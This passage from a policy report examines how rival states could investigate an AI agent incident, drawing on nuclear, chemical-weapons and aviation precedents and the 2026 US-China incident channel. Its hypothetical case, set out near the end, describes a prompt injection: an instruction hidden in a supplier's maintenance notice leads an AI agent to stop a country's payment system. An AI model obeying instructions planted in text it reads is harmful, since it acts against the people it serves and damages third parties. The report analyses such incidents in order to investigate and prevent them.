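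*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes another design, which does not require both sides to trust the same processor. Devices on every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre would fingerprint the traffic, and optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the foreign inspectors received. The inspectors could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. This would provide the second record that a sealed log lacks, at least for instructions that arrived over the network.

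The team calculates that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand. The same number of checks would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a single hidden order among a million records. Investigators of the clearing failure would know roughly when it happened, so they should demand every record from those hours instead of a random sample.

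Nobody has yet built the complete device, though its designers think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Related trials began in 2026. The hardware company Amodo is testing network taps on a rack of AI chips so that outsiders can recompute what the chips did, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing has a government-funded team that tries to defeat such tools and publishes both the failures and the successes. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical methods until engineers made substantial progress, and these trials are too early to change that judgement.

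#### Interviews

Only interviews can reveal a spoken order. They need no new technology, and investigators could begin them within days. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well interviews work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how well they lie. An order that passed through twenty engineers would be harder to hide than one an official gave to a single employee.

To make lying harder, investigators should question the staff separately, before any of them has seen the sealed log entries, and then compare their answers with the entries. For example, an engineer might say that nobody touched the agent that night, when the log shows a login from his account at two in the morning. He would have to explain the login. He might be lying, or someone might have stolen his password.

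## Proposals for AI incident channels and international investigators

B would need A's consent to use any of these methods, even interviews, and A would probably give it more readily before an incident than after one. The United States and China have started with an easier step, the incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, but China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, they then held no formal discussion of AI risks until Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed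 in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

The incident channel came out of trade negotiations. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during economic consultations in September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that weekend's talks included a proposal for mutual warnings, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Xi visited Washington a few days later, and each government then published its own summary. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

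| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

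Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." The White House said both leaders had agreed to use this name, but China's summary keeps the old term. The difference is probably cosmetic, though the officials who run the channel will need one definition of what it covers.

China's ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. There may therefore be two lines of communication, and nobody has said which one a government should use when it cannot tell whether a company or an army ran the AI agent.

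On 10 November Bessent said the two countries would keep competing over AI but had to work together to avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but Xinhua's account does not mention that either, and neither government has described it publicly.

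The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). By 5 December neither government had announced that the channel was working.

#### What nobody has specified

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

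Governments were more precise after Chernobyl. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the explosion.

| Question | US-China AI channel | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | Not specified beyond "incidents" | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and endanger people in another state |
| Who receives it? | Not specified | A contact point that each state keeps open at all times |
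| How soon? | "Prompt", in Bessent's description | "Forthwith" |
| What must it contain? | Not specified | The accident's nature, time and location, then details such as the assumed cause |
| What follows? | Not specified | The state must answer further questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable |

The nuclear convention gives nobody a right to inspect the damaged reactor, and it lets states decide whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon. But an official who receives a call under it knows what to ask. An AI channel could copy most of the right-hand column in a few pages. The trigger would be the hardest part to write, because the harm from an AI system has no single measure like radiation. Gomez and colleagues' escalation criteria would be a reasonable first draft.

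### Would anyone answer?

In 2024, Christian Ruhl argued for a US-China hotline for AI incidents in the American legal publication Lawfare, two years before the governments agreed to a channel. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson warned about ambiguous incidents and Tianjiao Jiang proposed a military hotline, both as part of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also warns that mistrustful powers could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation.

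The best precedent for an AI incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages had taken hours to arrive. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. Anyone watching the aircraft could soon check Johnson's claim. If a state said that its AI agent had acted without orders, that would be much harder to verify.

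In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange routine arms control notices, for warnings about cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the United States used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in its election. Russia denied the accusation, and the dispute continued.

China has a poorer record of answering. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In 2022 China suspended several military dialogues in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China refused a request from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe.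 China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

This objection is serious, because a dispute over a stopped payment system would create a similar atmosphere. But Austin was asking a minister to talk, and in China agreeing to do so would have been a political decision. A duty desk, by contrast, can acknowledge a written alert without conceding anything, and the sender has proof of when the alert arrived. China also kept talking through diplomats that week, so a government that refuses one kind of contact may still accept another.

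Practice would help too. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. The nuclear risk reduction centres worked this way for decades, with staff on duty around the clock exchanging routine messages. An AI desk that handled a minor incident every few weeks would be more likely to have someone on duty when B's banks stopped paying wages.

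China's motives may also differ this time. During the balloon crisis it had little to learn from Austin, but in an AI incident either country may need to know quickly what the other's AI agent is doing on its own networks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, according to Chen.

### Sharing incidents that nobody disputes

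Several proposals would have the two countries exchange information regularly, whether or not there was a crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls for "selective sharing", in which each government would pass on what helps both and withhold what would help a competitor. Samm Sacks of New America, another Washington think tank, told Reuters that a way to share observations and jointly monitor AI safety incidents would be an important starting point. In a more detailed version, companies would report incidents voluntarily and in confidence, and a joint working group would review them. Tsinghua CISS suggests beginning with misuse by criminals and other non-state actors, where neither government has to defend its own conduct.

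Aviation and naval practice offer encouraging examples. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers and removed their names before sharing the lessons. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies, whose ships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding, agreed on rules of behaviour at sea and on regular meetings to review incidents. Officers kept meeting, away from the press, through most later Cold War crises.

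One difficulty with copying aviation's incident reporting for AI is that companies might not get the legal protection that pilots do. Pilots report to NASA partly because the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that they report in time. A US-China working group could not offer OpenAI similar protection from California's attorney general, so the companies with the worst incidents might be the least likely to report them.

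Others could use a description of how someone hijacked an agent to do it again. The working group could partly avoid this problem by asking for the type of failure and the fix, and by letting companies repair a flaw before describing it. Software companies already handle security flaws in roughly this way.

The hardest problem is that a group with equal numbers from each country would have no way to settle a disagreement, just as the joint team in Wuhan had none. The navies avoided this mostly by discussing how to prevent the next collision. An AI group would probably do best to leave disputed incidents to somebody else, but its members would already know one another when a dispute arose and might have agreed on how to copy a log. The group would need engineers who can compare agent logs as well as diplomats who can commit their governments.

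### Investigators with treaty powers

A stronger proposal is a treaty body that could investigate suspicious incidents, with access rights that states had accepted beforehand. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a similar provision. Any member can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of the Council's members vote against it within twelve hours.

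No state has used this power since the convention came into force in 1997. A state that demands an inspection makes an open accusation, may look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and invites a demand in return. The procedure's protections for secrets would also defeat an AI inquiry. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, though it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns by other means. Inspectors looking for a chemical can often manage without the computers, but in the clearing case the computers hold the evidence, so a treaty would have to specify which records the company must show and for which hours.

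#### An agency like the IAEA

Some people want a permanent institution. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke favourably of the idea the following month. Such an agency could hire its own engineers, run its own laboratory and build up experience between incidents, which a panel assembled in a week by two hostile governments could not do.

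The IAEA's dispute with North Korea shows what such powers can and cannot do. In 1992 the agency's analysis of samples from North Korea did not match the country's declaration about its plutonium. The agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never established the full history of the plutonium, but their private suspicion had led to a specific request that North Korea publicly refused. The agency could then refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Referral would be an empty threat against the United States or China, because each can veto the Council's resolutions.

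#### Objections from both capitals

James Lewis, an American specialist in cybersecurity diplomacy, doubts that arms control is a good model for AI. Inspectors can count missiles and measure plutonium, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another copy. This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits AI systems. It has less force against appointing an incident investigator, who would only have to reconstruct what happened on known computers over a few hours.

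The politics are more discouraging. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. A year later the same administration agreed to an incident channel with China, so it evidently objects less to dealing with its main rival than to answering to a global institution. China, by contrast, wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and in July 2025 proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. A narrow agreement between the two countries, using a laboratory and experts from elsewhere, would require the fewest concessions from Washington, and Beijing has already accepted a bilateral arrangement for the incident channel.

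China also fears that safety rules will become technological barriers. Its 2023 initiative on AI governance opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to obstruct other countries' development. An inquiry that found a Chinese model unsafe could give Washington a new reason to restrict it. Recent events have not eased this fear, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improvement in relations. Investigators could promise to publish only what concerned the incident, and the two governments could agree not to cite a report in trade measures, though the second promise would be harder to keep.

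Both countries would worry about espionage, with good reason. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and the reports made later denials harder to believe. The company in State A would have much more to lose than a factory's layout, because an inspector could carry out a copy of its model weights on portable equipment. An inquiry should therefore never let inspectors hold the weights. They could instead choose the tests and watch the company's engineers run them. This would leave A some room to cheat, but B might have to accept that to get any test at all.

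### How the proposals compare with past inquiries

The table lists seven features of the earlier inquiries. "Established" means that several cases show the feature served a particular purpose, "suggestive" means that the evidence is thin or mixed, and "untested" means that no past case isolates the feature's effect. Nobody has yet tried any of them in an AI incident between rivals.

| Feature | Past experience | Rating | Where the proposals stand |
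|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before the incident | Annex 13 settled in advance who investigates a crash, though Iran still kept the recorders for six months | Established for opening an inquiry, not for getting the evidence | A treaty investigator or agency would have it; the channel has none |
| Outside members with the deciding votes | Russia accepted such a panel's report in 1905; Turkey rejected one in 2011 | Suggestive | An agency could supply them; a two-country working group would have none |
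| Early preservation of evidence | Samples that the OPCW had kept since 2014 helped to trace the Khan Shaykhun sarin; in Douma, inspectors arrived after the burials | Established | Missing from the US-China texts; an alert could include the request |
| Examination in a third country | French and Brazilian laboratories read flight recorders in front of the states concerned | Established for recordings | Any of the proposals could add it |
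| A stated standard of proof | Inquiries have used standards from "reasonable grounds" to "beyond reasonable doubt", and states rejected findings at both ends | Untested | An investigator could adopt one; alerts and working groups do not need one |
| Separation of cause from blame | It helped to get inspectors into Syria but broke down over the Douma cylinders | Suggestive | A working group could keep to causes more easily than an investigator of a disputed attack |
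| Published dissent | Annex 13 lets states append their comments; the OPCW's silence about its toxicologists damaged trust | Suggestive | Any written report could include it |

The established features all concern opening an inquiry, preserving the evidence and interpreting it honestly. Features meant to make a government accept the result have weaker support. Negotiators with limited time should therefore start with preserving evidence and a laboratory. These are also the cheapest items in the table, and both governments can accept them without admitting anything.

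### The clearing failure, from the first hour to the final report

Suppose A and B had signed a short protocol a year before the failure. It names a duty desk in each capital, a laboratory in a third country and twenty outside experts whom both governments have approved. It creates no agency and gives nobody a right to enter a building by force.

#### The first day

Within an hour of the failure, B's duty officer sends a written alert to A's duty officer. B's officer gives the time, the system that stopped and the network addresses that the commands came from, without accusing anyone. In the same alert, the officer asks A to have the company cut off the agent's access to B's networks and delete nothing. A's officer acknowledges the message and promises an update within six hours, but does not pass on any quick denial from the company.

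By evening the company has copied its logs and set aside the exact version of the model that was running. It sends the laboratory a digital fingerprint of each. B does the same with its traffic records and takes an image of the damaged computers before its technicians rebuild them. These late fingerprints are weaker protection than a sealed log, but they prevent either side from changing its evidence once it has seen the other's.

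#### The first month

In the first week the governments form a panel of five. Each appoints one member, and together they choose the other three from the approved list, by lot if they cannot agree. The panel's mandate is to find out which commands stopped the system, who or what sent them and why, whatever the nationality of those responsible. The panel does not consider compensation or whether A should license such agents. It may make a finding about A's government only if it has seen records that could show whether that government gave an order.

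The laboratory examines B's traffic records with experts from A in the room. A does not want the company's log to leave the country, so the panel reads it at the company's offices and checks it against the fingerprint. The panel interviews the engineers one at a time, before showing them any log entries.

Rerunning the agent is harder, because the company's model and B's clearing software have to run together in one place. Since there is no trusted neutral facility, B builds a simplified imitation of its system with no real account data or passwords. The company's engineers connect the agent to it on an isolated computer, and the panel chooses the tests.

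#### The report

Suppose all forty commands B received also appear in the company's log, and in the reruns the agent sends them only after reading a maintenance notice on a supplier's website, where somebody had hidden an instruction. The panel can then state, on clear and convincing evidence, that the company's agent stopped the payments, and that the notice probably caused it to do so. The panel asks A for the security services' records of any contact with the supplier, but A refuses.

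The panel sends both governments a draft in the third month and gives them thirty days to comment. The final report, issued four or five months after the failure, gives the standard of proof for each finding and lists the records that A withheld. It reaches no finding about who planted the notice, so B's government still does not know whether A ordered the attack. B's member dissents, arguing that A's refusal deserves more weight. Because A's member signed the finding about the agent, B's banks have a strong claim against the company. Other users of the agent can also protect themselves from the same trick.

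#### Where each side could stop it

| Stage | How A could block it | How B could block it | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Leave the message unanswered | Accuse A in public before sending it | The sender can prove when its message arrived |
| Preservation | Let the company delete logs, or classify them | Rebuild its computers without copying them | The other side can still lodge its own records |
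| Panel | Refuse to appoint a member | Demand a mandate that presumes an attack | The outside members could begin without the missing one, if the protocol allowed it |
| Examination | Withhold the log or the staff | Withhold its traffic records or the imitation system | The panel can report on one side's evidence and list the gaps |
| Report | Delay its comments or forbid the release of secrets | Leak the draft, or retaliate before the panel finishes | The panel can publish after thirty days, without the secrets |

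B could also hinder the investigation. Its technicians will be under enormous pressure to restart the payments and could accidentally destroy the best evidence. Its bank regulator may not want foreigners to learn that the clearing system accepted commands from an outside agent. And its politicians may find it hard to wait four months when the public has already decided that A is guilty.

A's power to withhold the log is the most damaging of these blocks, and the protocol cannot remove it, but it can discourage A from using it. The governments could agree in advance that a state may keep a record secret if it lets one outside member of the panel read it and confirm that it has no bearing on the incident. A could then protect an unrelated intelligence operation. If A refused even this review, other governments would have better grounds to suspect that the record contained an order.
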